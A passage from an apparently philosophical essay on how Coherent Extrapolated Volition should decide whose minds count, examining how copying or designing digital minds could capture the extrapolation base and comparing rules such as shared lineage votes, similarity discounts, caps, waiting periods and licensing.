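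In Moret's version, existing beings decide whether to create such minds. Their extrapolated selves would understand that any new mind will count once it exists, so Moret expects them to avoid creating minds that would take over. This prevents the AI from choosing its own electorate to make its task easier, but a majority can still choose its successors, much as the members of a delegated base do when they vote on membership. If people prefer what they grew up with, supporters of P will see that P produces more supporters of P, and may consider that an advantage.

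Moret wants to include future minds mainly to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale. Humans might want to spread wildlife to other planets or run detailed simulations of history, and either could create vast numbers of suffering beings. In Sentientist CEV, those beings would enter the extrapolation base as soon as they existed. There would be so many of them, and they would want so badly not to suffer, that the AI would almost certainly stop the suffering. But some of them would have to suffer first, because they aren't counted until they exist. How long they suffer depends on how quickly the AI repeats the extrapolation and whether it can undo its earlier actions.

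One objection is that the base would include predators, whose extrapolated wishes might be violent. Moret replies that it would also include their potential victims, whose wish to avoid intense suffering would weigh heavily against any such plan. Another objection is that most people would vote against giving animals and digital minds a say. Moret answers that this assumes only humans have a democratic claim, whereas the all-affected principle gives every sentient being such a claim. Past decision-makers might have excluded many powerless humans because it seemed natural at the time.

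Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, objects that CEV would in effect replace humanity with an enhanced version of itself, because today's people would not accept the values of their distant successors. Moret replies that extrapolation changes only the AI's models of people. The AI would replace actual people only if better-informed and more reasonable versions of them would want that, and Moret finds it implausible that they would want to kill everyone and start again.

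Another difficulty with the headcount rule is that ants would outnumber humans by more than two million to one, since there are an estimated 20 quadrillion of them. Even if doubts about ant sentience reduced each ant's weight to a hundredth of a human's, humans would still have a negligible share of the total.

Moret does not claim that we should adopt Sentientist CEV all things considered. An AI that valued digital minds might create many of them but fail to detect their suffering. An AI that valued them less would have fewer opportunities to make this mistake. A technical error might also make the AI maximise the opposite of what everyone wanted. And if powerful people strongly preferred ordinary CEV, pressing for Sentientist CEV might provoke a backlash that left animals and digital minds worse off.

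### Every possible human

A comment on *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* suggests removing the connection between the base and the actual population. Who is alive at any moment depends on birth rates, technology and historical accident, as well as deliberate copying. The AI could instead extrapolate all the humans who could have existed. Its actions do not change who is possible, so there would be no loop. Making a trillion copies of himself would not help the story's villain either, because his mind would already be included among the possible minds.

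Wei Dai replies that the AI would need a definition of "human" that could pick out human minds from the space of all possible minds. The designers might choose a prototype and count every mind within a certain distance of it, but the result would then depend entirely on the prototype. If they may choose any prototype, they can produce any result they like, and might as well have the AI extrapolate only themselves. If they use the average of all existing humans, the villain can copy himself again. With a trillion copies among eight billion other people, he would make up more than 99% of the population being averaged.

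Alexandros answers that CEV needs a definition of "human" anyway. He suggests that the AI could learn one from existing people, as a program learns to recognise cats from examples, and then extrapolate every possible mind that fits. A similar suggestion is to include every possible mind that falls between the most unusual humans. Adding near-identical copies would hardly change that range, but a single very strange mind could extend it a long way, so someone who wanted to influence the result would build one extreme mind instead of a trillion ordinary ones. Alexandros also recognises that killing people could still affect the definition by removing some kinds of mind from the examples.

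MugaSofer also argues that for every possible human mind there is another with exactly opposite preferences. If both count equally, their scores for every action add up to zero and the AI has no reason to do anything. The designers could count only minds with broadly human values, but then they would have to specify those values, which they wanted to learn from the extrapolation.

Vladimir_Nesov, another commenter, observes that if the AI uses the wishes of people in general, it might be correct to ignore people living now when constructing the future. Including all possible people in the base would prevent anyone from manipulating it by creating minds, but it would also give almost no weight to those who have to live with the result, because the eight billion people alive now are a tiny fraction of all possible people.

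### Weighting people by their chance of existing

One compromise between counting every possible person and counting only those who already exist would be to weight people by the probability that they will exist. Someone already alive would get full weight, a child whom a couple will probably have would get most of it, and a mind that nobody is likely to build would get almost none. Arrhenius suggests this kind of weighting for people who may have something at stake, and the compromise extends it to people who may exist. But the probabilities depend on what the AI does, and there are several ways to calculate them.

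The AI could calculate them separately for each action. If p(i|x) is the probability that person i will exist if the AI does x, the score for x is

S(x) = Σ p(i|x) · v(i)(x), summed over all possible people i.

Suppose each person gives 1 to the policy they favour and 0 to the other. If P and Q each produce 100 people, 60 of whom favour the policy that produced them, both score 60. If Q would produce 200 people in the same proportions, it scores 120 and wins. The AI no longer cycles between policies, but it now favours whichever policy produces the most people who approve of it, which is the reward hacking that Moret wanted to avoid. Using averages would remove the advantage of a larger population, but a policy that produced 99% approval would still beat one that produced 60%.

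Alternatively, the AI could make a single forecast of who will exist, using its own probability r of choosing Q. If people want what they did not grow up with, expected support for Q is

0.4r + 0.6(1 − r) = 0.6 − 0.2r.

If the AI is sure that it will choose P, then r is 0, support for Q is 60%, and it should choose Q. If it is sure that it will choose Q, support for Q is 40% and it should choose P. Its forecast is consistent only if r is one half, when the two policies tie and it can toss a coin. If people instead prefer what they grew up with, expected support for Q is 0.4 + 0.2r. Whichever policy the AI is sure it will choose then wins, so its forecast determines the result. In both cases, the loop is now within the AI's prediction of its own behaviour rather than across the sequence of rounds.

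The loop within a round can be broken only if the probabilities do not depend on the choice. The AI could count the people who would probably exist if it did nothing, but this would include many people whom its actions will prevent from existing and leave out others whom those actions will create. The loop would also return in the next round, because the new forecast would start from a population shaped by the last result. The designers could prevent this by always using the original forecast, but the fixed base would then include people who never existed.

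People can also influence a forecast before the AI reads it. If a company had the hardware and a credible plan to build a billion minds, those minds would gain weight in the forecast before the company built any of them.

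## Gaining weight by creating new minds

If a base counts only minds that already exist, a company that wants more weight has to create its supporters before the AI reads anyone's mind. Announcing plans to create them has no effect. In Wei Dai's *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, a man creates his supporters in a week.

### Dr. Evil's trillion copies

In 2045, Dr. Evil is losing a race against the Singularity Institute to build the first machine intelligence. The institute's AI is in final testing and will start CEV in a week, giving every human equal weight. Dr. Evil can scan a brain and emulate it on a computer, but his emulations run too slowly for him to catch up. Then he realises that he may not have to, because emulated humans surely count as human, and a trillion copies of himself would leave everyone else with less than 1% of the weight.

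He has storage for only a few hundred emulations, so he compresses them. A trillion identical copies take up little more room than one, because the archive stores their shared data only once. But the AI might count identical copies as a single person, so before compressing them he gives each copy a unique experience, and the archive still barely fits.

The differences between the copies would have to be tiny. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that a human brain would take about 100 terabytes to store, at one byte for each connection between brain cells. If Dr. Evil has room for 300 brains, he can store about 30 kilobytes of differences for each of his trillion copies, roughly the size of a 5,000-word text file.

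With today's population of about 8.3 billion, everyone else's share of the weight, counting in billions, would be

8.3 / (1,000 + 8.3) = 0.8%.

If the AI added up weighted scores, other people would have to care roughly 120 times as strongly as the copies to outweigh them. CEV is based on agreement instead, which may make the problem worse. One commenter, Elithrion, points out that there would be more coherence among the 99% of humans who are Dr. Evil than among the 1% who are not.

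Other commenters thought the plan would defeat itself, because if Dr. Evil wants to rule the world personally, so does each copy, and almost a trillion of them will object to any particular one ruling. JoshuaZ replied that the plan still works if Dr. Evil doesn't mind which copy rules, or if he simply wants to destroy the world. Bostrom and Shulman similarly point out that copying an AI whose goals do not refer to itself produces a whole population with the same motives. Copying therefore works better for advancing a cause than for advancing a personal ambition.

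Vladimir_Nesov suggested that extrapolation might reform Dr. Evil, who might then want to undo the trick. Baughn answered that we should assume he would still be evil after enough reflection. Carl Shulman added that there is little evidence that thinking faster and knowing more would radically change someone's desire for status. Designers who rely on extrapolation to make copying harmless have to be right about every mind that anyone might copy.

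### Copies made for another reason

The scientist who copies himself to test hypotheses could have the same effect by accident. He would have more than 99% of the weight if the AI read minds while a trillion branches of him were at work, but only one part in 8.3 billion if it read them after he had merged or discarded the branches. He would have deceived nobody, and the commenter who imagined him thinks it is unclear whether the AI should count each branch as a person.

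Someone who knew the date of the count could exploit this deliberately. In another comment, Zaire is due to share a pie equally with two other people. He splits himself in two, each half takes a quarter of the pie, and the halves merge again, so he ends up with half the pie instead of a third. Temporary copies would work just as well against an AI that counts minds on a known day, and they would be gone by the next day, so they could not be disqualified afterward.

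### How quickly a small faction can take over

Fixing the base at launch limits Dr. Evil to one attempt, though it doesn't stop him from making his copies beforehand. A rolling base gives a faction another attempt at every round, so it can start small. Suppose a faction has one member in a base of 100 and doubles between rounds, while the number of other members stays at 99.

| Doublings | Members of the faction | Share of the base |
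|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5% |
| 5 | 32 | 24.4% |
| 6 | 64 | 39.3% |
| 7 | 128 | 56.4% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91.2% |

After three doublings the faction has less than 8% of the weight, which might not alarm anyone. After six, the others still have a majority and could vote to change the rules, if the rules allow it. After seven, the faction has 128 members out of 227 and can block any change.

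Each time a faction doubles in size, its ratio of members to non-members also doubles. A faction that starts with share s of the population therefore reaches half after log₂((1 − s)/s) doublings. That is between six and seven doublings for a faction with 1%, just under ten for one with 0.1%, and just under 33 for a single person among 8.3 billion. A faction that starts with a tenth as many members needs only three or four more doublings.

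The others can delay a 1% faction's majority by growing too. If they grow by half each round while the faction doubles, the faction's size relative to theirs rises by only a third per round, and it needs 16 rounds instead of seven to outnumber them. If they double as well, the shares never change, but everyone has to keep buying more hardware to maintain them.

A human group that grows by 3.5% a year doubles in about 20 years, so seven doublings take 140 years. Digital minds need only more hardware to multiply, and Shulman and Bostrom expect people to keep building it as long as its earnings cover the cost. A faction of minds that earned enough to cover their hardware would not need a rich supporter or even a political aim. The most profitable kind of mind could become a majority because customers kept ordering it, and its values would then determine the result.

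### Other ways to change the count

Making exact copies is the most predictable method, but the AI may count them all as one. Bostrom and Shulman think that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one, other things being equal. This is a reason to count both, at least when considering their welfare.

Dr. Evil's near copies reduce that risk but create another. A commenter called red75 imagines two copies who agree to merge later. One then has a sudden insight that changes its goals, and it cannot persuade the other to abandon the agreement. Someone who makes copies to win a vote wants each copy's experience to differ enough for the AI to notice, but not enough to change the copy's mind.

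A company could also design new minds to hold a particular view, without starting from anyone who already holds it. This is harder, because the view has to survive extrapolation. People with good intentions might use this method too. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that humans might protect themselves by creating a supermajority of contented digital minds that want to uphold human rights and privileges. They ask whether it is objectionable to engineer minds so that they will consent. Anyone who wanted different rules would have good reason to call the creation of such a supermajority capture too.

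Having more children is slower and less reliable than making copies. Suppose 70% of children take their parents' side on some question and the rest take the other side. A hundred children then add 40 votes to their parents' margin, whereas a hundred copies add 100. When a commenter on Dai's story offered the growth of ethnic minorities in the United States as an example of the same process, NancyLebovitz replied that these groups would not form a single power bloc.

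The remaining method is to remove opponents. One commenter thought this was the easier way to manipulate CEV, since Dr. Evil would only need to kill everyone who disagrees with him. Removing an opponent changes the margin by one, as adding a supporter does. If ten people in a base of 1,000 support a plan and the rest oppose it, the supporters need either 981 more supporters or 981 fewer opponents to win.

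An attacker can do both at once with digital minds by deleting an opponent and running a supporter on the same computer. Each replacement changes the margin by two, so 491 replacements are enough. Bostrom and Shulman warn that such attacks could also be profitable. Massacring a country's human population destroys its economy, but an attacker who replaces its digital minds and leaves the hardware intact takes over what it produces.

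### Equal votes or unlimited copying

Suppose every person has one vote, digital minds count as persons, and anyone may create as many as they can afford. People could then buy political power by paying to run more minds. If running a mind cost a dollar a day, someone could buy a majority of the world's votes for about $8.3 billion by running enough minds on the day of the count, then delete them the next morning.

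Bostrom and Shulman therefore see a choice between changing the rule of equal votes and regulating the creation of minds. A society could avoid this choice by denying digital minds any political standing, but that would exclude minds like Emma, who have as much interest in having a say as anyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse face the same difficulty. It seems to them that digital beings with genuine moral standing should have political representation, but that "one AI instance, one vote" would give most power to whichever of them copied themselves fastest.

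Shulman and Bostrom use an example about humans to answer the objection that regulating the creation of digital minds attacks reproductive freedom. If people could pour garden debris into a machine and have a baby every few minutes, societies would surely limit how many they had, perhaps by quota or by requiring parents to deposit enough money to support each child. A similar limit on digital minds does not discriminate against them, because we would accept it for ourselves in those circumstances.

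Enforcement is the harder problem. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would have to monitor any hardware that could house digital minds, including privately owned computers. They suggest digital inspectors that report any crime they find and then forget everything else they saw. Even so, Dr. Evil's trillion copies would be hard to find. They would make up most of the human race, but they fit in a single archive the size of a few hundred minds and do not have to be running.

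Changing how votes are allocated instead would leave people free to copy themselves but remove the political reason to do so. For example, the creator of duplicates might have to share a single vote with them. Shulman and Bostrom expect that humans would adopt some such rule if they could duplicate themselves, so that elections weren't decided by who could afford the most "voting-clones". Someone would still have to identify the duplicates, though this may be easier for an AI that can extrapolate a mind than for an election official.

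### Whether the copies have a fair claim

In a comment on the story, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that CEV would be right to obey Dr. Evil's copies, and that the problem was with the universe. He reasoned that once most conscious beings are Dr. Evil, giving Dr. Evil what he wants really does become important. Alexander compared him to a utility monster, a creature imagined by the philosopher Robert Nozick that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that maximising total welfare means sacrificing everyone to it.

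Alexander hoped the AI could prevent this by committing to kill all the copies of anyone who made a trillion of them. People who understood its code would then not make the copies, and everyone else would be better off. Wei Dai asked whose wishes would lead the AI to make such a commitment. If Dr. Evil already has 99% of the weight, a policy of killing his copies scores very badly. Alexander agreed and withdrew the proposal, because the AI would deter later imitators but would not punish Dr. Evil.

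A captured base will therefore protect the person who captured it from competitors. Designers who want a deterrent must write it in before launch, which means deciding for themselves that some minds should count for less. Yudkowsky wanted to leave that kind of decision to the people in the base.

Alexander's argument also assumes that the copies are conscious. Dr. Evil's copies are stored in an archive, where they feel and want nothing. Another commenter observed that they are only potentially distinct people until someone gives them enough computing power to develop separately. If potential people count, everyone else has many potential copies too.

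Suppose, though, that the copies are running and leading lives of their own. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same functionality and conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence. This is hard to deny for humans. A child whose parents had her only to gain another vote for their party matters as much as any other child.

Rules based on origin can also exclude people who threaten nobody. Blueberry, another commenter, would have started CEV with only people conceived without technological help, leaving out those born through IVF. The first members could admit them later, but ten trillion manufactured humans let in by mistake would outvote any attempt to remove them. NancyLebovitz feared that using this distinction for something so important would lead to prejudice.

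The opposing argument is that counting the copies rewards Dr. Evil for making them and gives everyone who can afford it a reason to do the same. Limiting the copies' political power, as Bostrom and Shulman suggest, would remove the reward without denying that the copies matter. Similarly, a doctor may give a life-saving treatment to the younger of two patients because the younger patient has more to gain, even though both have the same moral status.

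Such a limit might seem to punish the copies for what their maker did. This objection is weak in Dr. Evil's case, because every copy remembers thinking of the plan and carrying it out. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related instances of a mind might share responsibility, much as we hold people responsible for what they did when they were younger. The objection is stronger for a mind that a company designed to support its policies. That mind has no such memories and has done nothing wrong, but it would lose influence because of what the company did.

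Whether a trillion conscious copies should outvote everyone else depends largely on why each mind gets equal weight. If the weight reflects how much each mind has at stake, the copies should usually win, because together they have an enormous amount at stake. If it is a fair share in a decision that people have to make together, someone who turns one share into a trillion has taken other people's shares. The second view fits CEV better, because Yudkowsky chose the base partly as something people could agree on before launch, and nobody would knowingly agree to let Dr. Evil outvote them.

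But the second view becomes harder to accept the longer the copies live. After a century they might be a trillion people with different friends, jobs and opinions, who still had almost no say because they began as copies. Having begun as a copy may justify limiting someone's influence temporarily, but it is a poor reason to limit it permanently. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that democratic principles would entitle a digital supermajority to political control, including control over property rights. They also ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy.

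### Packing the House of Lords

British governments have faced a similar problem on a small scale, because the monarch could create new members of the House of Lords. In 1711 Robert Harley's Tory government was negotiating an end to the War of the Spanish Succession, and the Whig majority in the Lords opposed its terms. Queen Anne created twelve new peers, including Harley's son-in-law, and they took their seats on 2 January 1712. Lord Wharton, a Whig, is said to have asked whether they would vote separately or through their foreman, like a jury. The new peers gave the government a majority in the Lords, and it went on to make peace.

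In 1719 a Whig government tried to prevent a repeat with the Peerage Bill, which would have allowed only six more peerages than already existed, apart from replacements for those that died out and titles for the royal family. The government's more immediate fear was that the Prince of Wales, who supported a rival group of Whigs, would fill the Lords with his own supporters when he became king. A cap would have protected the existing peers' influence and made the Lords much harder for anyone else to change. The House of Commons rejected the bill by 269 votes to 177.

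The power to create peers mattered in 1832, when the Lords were blocking a bill to extend the vote and redistribute seats in the Commons. William IV reluctantly agreed to create as many peers as it took to pass the bill. Enough of its opponents then stayed away for it to pass without any new peers. In 1911 the government drew up a list of about 250 names and threatened to create hundreds of peers unless the Lords gave up their veto over most legislation. The Lords gave it up by 131 votes to 114.

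In both cases, the threat alone was enough. A company that could credibly threaten to run a billion copies might win concessions from the rest of the base without running any, so a rule that applies only to existing copies would come too late.

The history does not show that a cap is always fairer. Few people now regret that the Lords gave way in 1832, and the Peerage Bill would have ruled out the threat of new peers that made them do so. A limit on new digital minds could likewise protect an existing majority that deserved to lose. But the Lords had protections that a base of digital minds might lack. Only the monarch could create peers, everyone could see who they were, and a peer or his heir could later change sides.

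### How soon, and how many

*Futures with Digital Minds* reports a survey of 67 experts in February and March 2025. They included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers and other academics, and 7 professional forecasters. The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked only about those whose capacity to fare well or badly is at least roughly equal to a typical human's.

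The median expert gave a 20% chance that someone would create such a mind by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. The median for 2040 was about 50% among both the digital minds researchers and the AI specialists, 35% among the philosophers and other academics, and 15% among the seven forecasters.

The experts then assumed that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and estimated how long all digital minds together would take to match the welfare capacity of various numbers of humans. Their median answers were one year for a thousand humans, two years for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion. One digital mind might have the welfare capacity of many humans, so these estimates are not headcounts. Some experts expected much slower growth, over centuries or longer.

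Growing from a thousand minds to a trillion in nine years takes about 30 doublings, or one about every three and a half months. A faction that grew this fast while everyone else's numbers stayed the same could go from 1% of the population to a majority in about two years. Most experts also expected companies to lead production in the first decade, so a few firms might decide what most of these minds wanted.

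The experts were less confident that digital minds would get political rights. Assuming the first digital mind appears by 2040, the median expert gave a 70% chance that at least 10,000 would be consistently demanding civil rights ten years after it appeared. But they expected only 30% of citizens to support such rights by then, compared with 50% for basic protection from harm. Most leaned towards thinking that a ban on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good, and only eight of 65 thought it would be bad.

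The survey probably attracted people who already considered digital minds likely or important. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed a larger and more representative group of AI researchers, as well as members of the US public. The median estimate in both groups was an even chance of AI with subjective experience by 2050, the same year as in the smaller survey. This makes it seem less likely that the dates depend on who took part, but it does not support the much more speculative estimates of how fast digital minds would multiply.

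If the forecasts about rights are correct, public reluctance may keep digital minds from voting in ordinary elections for some time after they become numerous. A rolling base that counts every mind would still include them, because the AI would extrapolate their wishes whether or not they could legally vote.

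## Dividing, discounting and capping the weight of copies

A base can include digital minds without giving people an extra vote for every copy they make. Its designers could have related minds share one vote, count each copy for less than its original, or limit the total weight of all new minds. To apply most of these rules, the AI would have to count minds, and there may be no correct number for minds that can divide and merge.

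### One person on Monday, a thousand on Tuesday

In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, Schwitzgebel (2023) imagines an AI that thinks and feels much as a human does but can divide and merge at will. On Monday it is one individual. On Tuesday it divides into a thousand duplicates, which do different jobs. On Wednesday they merge into one individual who remembers everything the duplicates did and has Monday's values plus any changes from Tuesday. On Thursday it divides again, and 200 of the duplicates leave to live separate lives and never merge back.

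If each duplicate gets a full vote, the being can divide just before every election and make sure its favourite candidate wins. If all the duplicates share one vote and one income, the 200 who leave will be poor and have almost no say. They could avoid this by merging with the others, but each would cease to exist as a separate individual, which Schwitzgebel thinks might resemble a death sentence.

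In *Artificial Persons*, the philosophers Ned Howells-Whitaker and Seth Lazar doubt that there is a clear answer to how many persons such a system contains. It might also merge with unrelated systems, or restore itself from a saved copy. They think an AI with a sense of justice and its own idea of a good life would be a person, but that we could not simply apply the rules we made for humans to it. They don't conclude that such a system has no claim to be counted, but they propose no voting rule.

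The dilemma is partly arithmetic. If a lineage has n members and each has weight w, its total weight is n × w, so no rule can keep both w and the total fixed as n grows. Outsiders want the total fixed so that nobody gains by dividing, but members who lead separate lives want w fixed so that they don't lose influence whenever a relative divides.

### Sharing one vote

Suppose ten people have equal weight, and one of them, Ann, makes 90 copies of herself. Under the headcount rule, Ann and her copies now hold 91 of the 100 votes. If each lineage gets one vote instead, they still hold one vote in ten, and each of them has 1/91 of a vote.

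*Ideas wanted*, an online discussion of how democracy could work among emulated people, includes a proposal that everyone who has a vote today keeps it, and anyone who makes a copy divides their voting power with it. Total voting power never changes, so if copies share their original's opinions, the result changes only when somebody changes their mind. The AI needs to know only who descends from whom, so it doesn't have to decide whether Ann is now one person or 91.

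Ann could get around this rule by building new minds instead of copying herself. If every newly designed AI starts its own lineage, 90 AIs that want what Ann wants will add 90 new shares. Ancestry can also be unclear. In Bradley and Saad's example, Emma is a composite of thousands of people and has no single original.

The rule also makes it possible to steal most of a person's vote. Suppose someone steals a copy of Ben's mind and runs 90 altered versions of it. If Ben's lineage divides its share equally, the altered versions hold almost 99% of it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that we could ban attempts to simulate a living person without their consent. A lineage rule would need such a ban, or a provision that Ben shares his vote only with copies he agreed to make.

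The designers could instead require anyone who creates a mind, whether by copying or by design, to give it part of their own weight. Ann's 90 new AIs would then have to share her vote, as copies would. But if creators can choose how much to give, they may give nothing and produce people with no say. A minimum of a tenth of a vote would prevent this. Ann could then make nine copies, leaving all ten with a tenth each, and none of them could create anyone else without giving up their whole vote.

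The weak point is that people could sell their weight. A company might pay a thousand poor people to give most of their votes to minds it had designed. In ordinary elections, the secret ballot discourages vote-buying because a buyer can't check how the seller voted. Here the buyer would know what the new minds want, and the sellers could never take their votes back.

### Counting each copy for less

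Schwitzgebel considers giving AIs a fraction of a vote for a different reason. If we thought an AI had a 15% chance of deserving full human rights, we might give it 15% of a vote. Schwitzgebel finds this unsatisfactory, because if the AI does deserve equality, we have made it a second-class citizen, and if it doesn't, a large enough number of AIs could still do great harm with their fractional votes. At 15% of a vote each, Ann's copies would have 13.5 votes, and with her own vote the lineage would have 14.5 against nine, or 62% of the total.

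A discount that grows with each copy works better against large numbers. Blueberry, a commenter on *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, suggests that the first copy's desire should count for a tenth of the original's, the next for a hundredth, and so on. However many copies there are, the total cannot exceed

1 + 1/10 + 1/100 + … = 10/9.

Ann's lineage would then hold (10/9) / (9 + 10/9), or about 11%.

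This protection depends heavily on the fraction. If each copy counted half as much as the one before, the lineage would hold 18% of the weight. If each counted nine-tenths as much, it would hold 53%, a majority. If each counted a tenth as much, the last of Ann's 90 copies would have a weight of 1 divided by a one followed by 90 zeros. That hardly matters while the copies are identical, but if they become different people, most of them will have almost no say because they were made later.

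### Discounting similar minds

Blueberry defends the discount by arguing that minds with the same goals should count as one, whatever their experiences. The discount would then also apply to 90 newly designed AIs that all want what Ann wants. Other comments on the story suggest grouping similar minds and giving each group only slightly more weight than a single person.

A simple version works as follows. Let s(i,j) be the similarity of minds i and j, from 0 for completely different minds to 1 for identical ones. Each mind's weight is

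w(i) = 1 / Σ s(i,j), summed over every mind j, including i.

A mind unlike any other has a weight of 1. Ann and her 90 identical copies each have a weight of 1/91, so their lineage holds 10% of the total weight, the same share it has when its members split one vote.

But Ann can vary her copies in ways she does not care about, such as giving them different favourite colours, hobbies and childhood memories, while leaving their political aims alone. If this lowers the measured similarity between any two of them to 0.5, the lineage's share rises to 18%, and a similarity of 0.1 raises it to just over 50%.

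Kent (2019) faces the same problem in *Replication Ethics* when asking whether it is worth running the same emulated life many times. If a second, identical run of Alice's life adds no value, then a run in which one pixel of her visual field is briefly a slightly different shade should add almost none. An AI told to ignore only identical lives would probably produce tiny variations on one life, so it would need a measure of how different two lives are.

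Kent worries that under such a measure, some existing people might be so similar that the AI would value them less than the same number of more varied people. Defining any two existing human lives as infinitely far apart would protect everyone alive now, but Kent doubts that it would solve the problem permanently. If the space of possible lives is limited in the right mathematical sense, a large enough population must contain two lives that are as close together as we like.

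Kent writes about the value of lives, but the danger is more immediate with votes. Suppose six of the other nine people come from one close-knit village and have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, while the remaining three have no similarity to anyone. Each villager has a weight of 1/(1 + 5 × 0.8), or 0.2, and each of the other three has a weight of 1. If the villagers disagree with the other three about something, they outnumber them six to three but lose the weighted vote 1.2 to 3.

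Tiiba, another commenter on *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, compares this to an election with one vote for each party, in which a handful of cranks would have nearly as much influence as the Democrats. PhilGoetz points out that insane people would get a lot of weight and homogeneous cultures very little, and that Judaism, Christianity and Islam might each count as one person.

If the AI compares people's extrapolated values, this discount would also take weight away from people for agreeing. That is a problem because CEV acts where people's wishes agree, and Yudkowsky hoped that extrapolation would bring them closer together. Comparing memories and experiences instead would avoid this, but Ann can change those without affecting how her copies vote.

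The AI could avoid some of this unfairness by applying the discount only within a lineage, so that strangers who agree would keep their full votes. JoshuaZ asks whether identical twins who grew up together should then count for slightly less than two unrelated people. Nobody proposes this for human elections, and designers would probably want to exempt anyone born rather than copied.

### Counting hours of experience

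Before suggesting the discount, Blueberry considered counting hours of distinct experience. If someone who has lived for 300,000 hours (about 34 years) makes a copy of themselves, the copy adds only the hours it lives afterwards, so after one hour it counts as 1/300,000 of a person.

Blueberry rejected the idea because enough copies would still outweigh everyone on Earth. The objection is sound because copies can go on living. A trillion copies would match everyone else once each had spent about 2,500 hours (15 weeks) apart. But Blueberry suggested that ten trillion copies with one unique hour each would be enough, and they would count as only about 33 million people, or less than half a percent of today's population.

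If all ten people in Ann's group start with 300,000 hours, her lineage holds 10% of the weight when she makes the copies. Its share passes 50% after about three years and four months, and reaches 70% after ten years. Unlike a shared vote, this rule lets the copies gain weight as they lead lives of their own. But if the AI applies it to everyone, a 60-year-old counts three times as much as a 20-year-old.

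In a related proposal in *Ideas wanted*, each citizen contributes some memories, such as losing a child or living in poverty, to an artificial representative instead of electing a leader. Whoever builds the representative merges memories that are nearly the same. Ann's copies would add little at first because they all remember the same life, but they could add more by having new experiences. A company could presumably also manufacture memories that supported its policies.

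Another suggestion, from the comments on *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, is to weight minds by how much computing they are expected to do in future. This deals with someone who runs a huge number of copies very slowly to keep costs down. Ninety-one copies that each run at 1/91 of normal speed would together have the weight of one normal person. But anyone who could afford more hardware would have more weight, as the commenter admits. The AI would also have to predict how much computing each mind will do, which may depend on what the AI decides.

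### Waiting periods and cut-off dates

One contributor to *Ideas wanted* would make copies wait 18 years to vote, as children do, so that they have time to become different from their originals. This would stop anyone from gaining influence by making copies just before a round and deleting them just after. It would also give everyone else 18 years to persuade the copies or change the rules before the weight of Ann's lineage rose from 10% to 91%.

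The designers would have to decide whether to measure the 18-year wait in experienced time or calendar time. Schwitzgebel mentions AIs that might experience a thousand years in a single day. Such a mind could complete 18 years of experience in 26 minutes, but would experience more than six million years if it had to wait 18 calendar years.

The contributor who suggests waiting rejects requiring copies to differ from the original by some percentage, because such a rule would be too easy to manipulate. Another contributor points out that emulated people could design their descendants far more precisely than parents can raise children. The government could require copies to differ in ways that made them vote differently, but then it might as well abolish voting and choose the policy itself.

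Living apart also doesn't guarantee that people will come to disagree. Kiley and Vaisey's surveys suggest that most adults keep their settled views on most questions for years, and before copying herself, Ann could choose the views she was most sure of.

A cut-off date is stricter. Blueberry would exclude anyone born after some date, such as 2005, from the first round of CEV, and let the people in that round decide whom to add. No copy made after that date can affect that round, however long its maker waits. But using the same cut-off for every round would produce a fixed base.

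### A ceiling for all newcomers

The designers could also cap the combined weight of everyone who arrives after launch, say at 20%. The original ten people then share the other 80%, or 8% each. Ann's copies hold the whole 20%, so her lineage has 28%, even if she makes a million copies.

This rule is simple, and it works equally well against copies, new designs and minds of uncertain ancestry. But it protects only the people who were there at the start. Ten children born after launch would each have 2% of the weight if nobody made copies, but 0.2% if Ann's 90 copies were in the same class.

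Each surviving original member would also gain weight as the others died. Once only two were left, each would have 40% of the total weight. Newcomers would therefore have to move into the main class at some point, perhaps after 18 years, and Ann's copies would move with them.

Using two separate bases could also cap the weight of copies. *Artificial Persons* asks whether humans and artificial persons might live under different constitutions and deal with each other as two peoples do, and whether individuals could choose to switch. If each people had its own base and joint decisions needed both to agree, copying would add no weight in those decisions. But a faction could still take over the digital side by copying itself, and the AI would have to decide which side an emulated human belongs to.

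### Licensing new minds

If creating a mind requires permission, every mind that exists can have a full vote. Nobody then has to measure similarity or trace ancestry to decide how much a mind's vote counts, and no copy is treated as a second-class citizen.

But the licensing authority would control who is in the electorate. If it refuses Ann a licence, her 90 copies never exist and she keeps 10% of the vote, whereas she and the copies would together hold 91% if it granted one. An authority that favoured Ann could give her control without breaking any rule about votes.

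A contributor to *Ideas wanted* expects licensing to fail in one of two ways. Either a huge majority of copies would be unlicensed and have no vote, or the government would brutally repress an illegal underworld of copies, because it would have to grant full rights to any copy that came into existence. The contributor compares this to copyright, which already tries to stop people from reproducing software, and thinks licensing would require government control over all software and hardware.

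Someone else in the discussion suggests a penalty that does not harm the copy. Anyone who makes an illegal copy loses their property, titles and rights, and the copy receives them. The reply is that an emulated person has no particular reason to prefer the original to the copy, so the penalty may not deter them. And if someone makes a hundred copies before being caught, each copy's share of the property may not be enough to live on.

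Licensing also has a drawback when it works. Another contributor says there is a limit to how happy you can make seven billion people. Most of the people a strict system prevents from existing would not have planned to take over anything.

### Thirty years later

Now suppose thirty years have passed and Ann's copies have become 90 different people. They have their own friends and jobs, and many of them disagree with Ann. The table compares each rule's results when the copies are new and identical with its results thirty years later.

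| Rule | Lineage's share at first | Lineage's share after 30 years | One copy's weight after 30 years, if an uncopied person has 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 91% | 91% | 1 |
| One share per lineage | 10% | 10% | 1/91 |
| Each further copy counts a tenth of the one before | 11% | 11% | 1/810 on average |
| Newcomers capped at 20% | 28% | 28% | 1/36 |
| Similarity discount | 10% | up to 91% | up to 1 |
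| Hours of distinct experience | 10% | 83% | 0.47 |
| Waiting period of 18 years | 10% | 91% | 1 |
| Cut-off date at launch | 10% | 10% | 0 |
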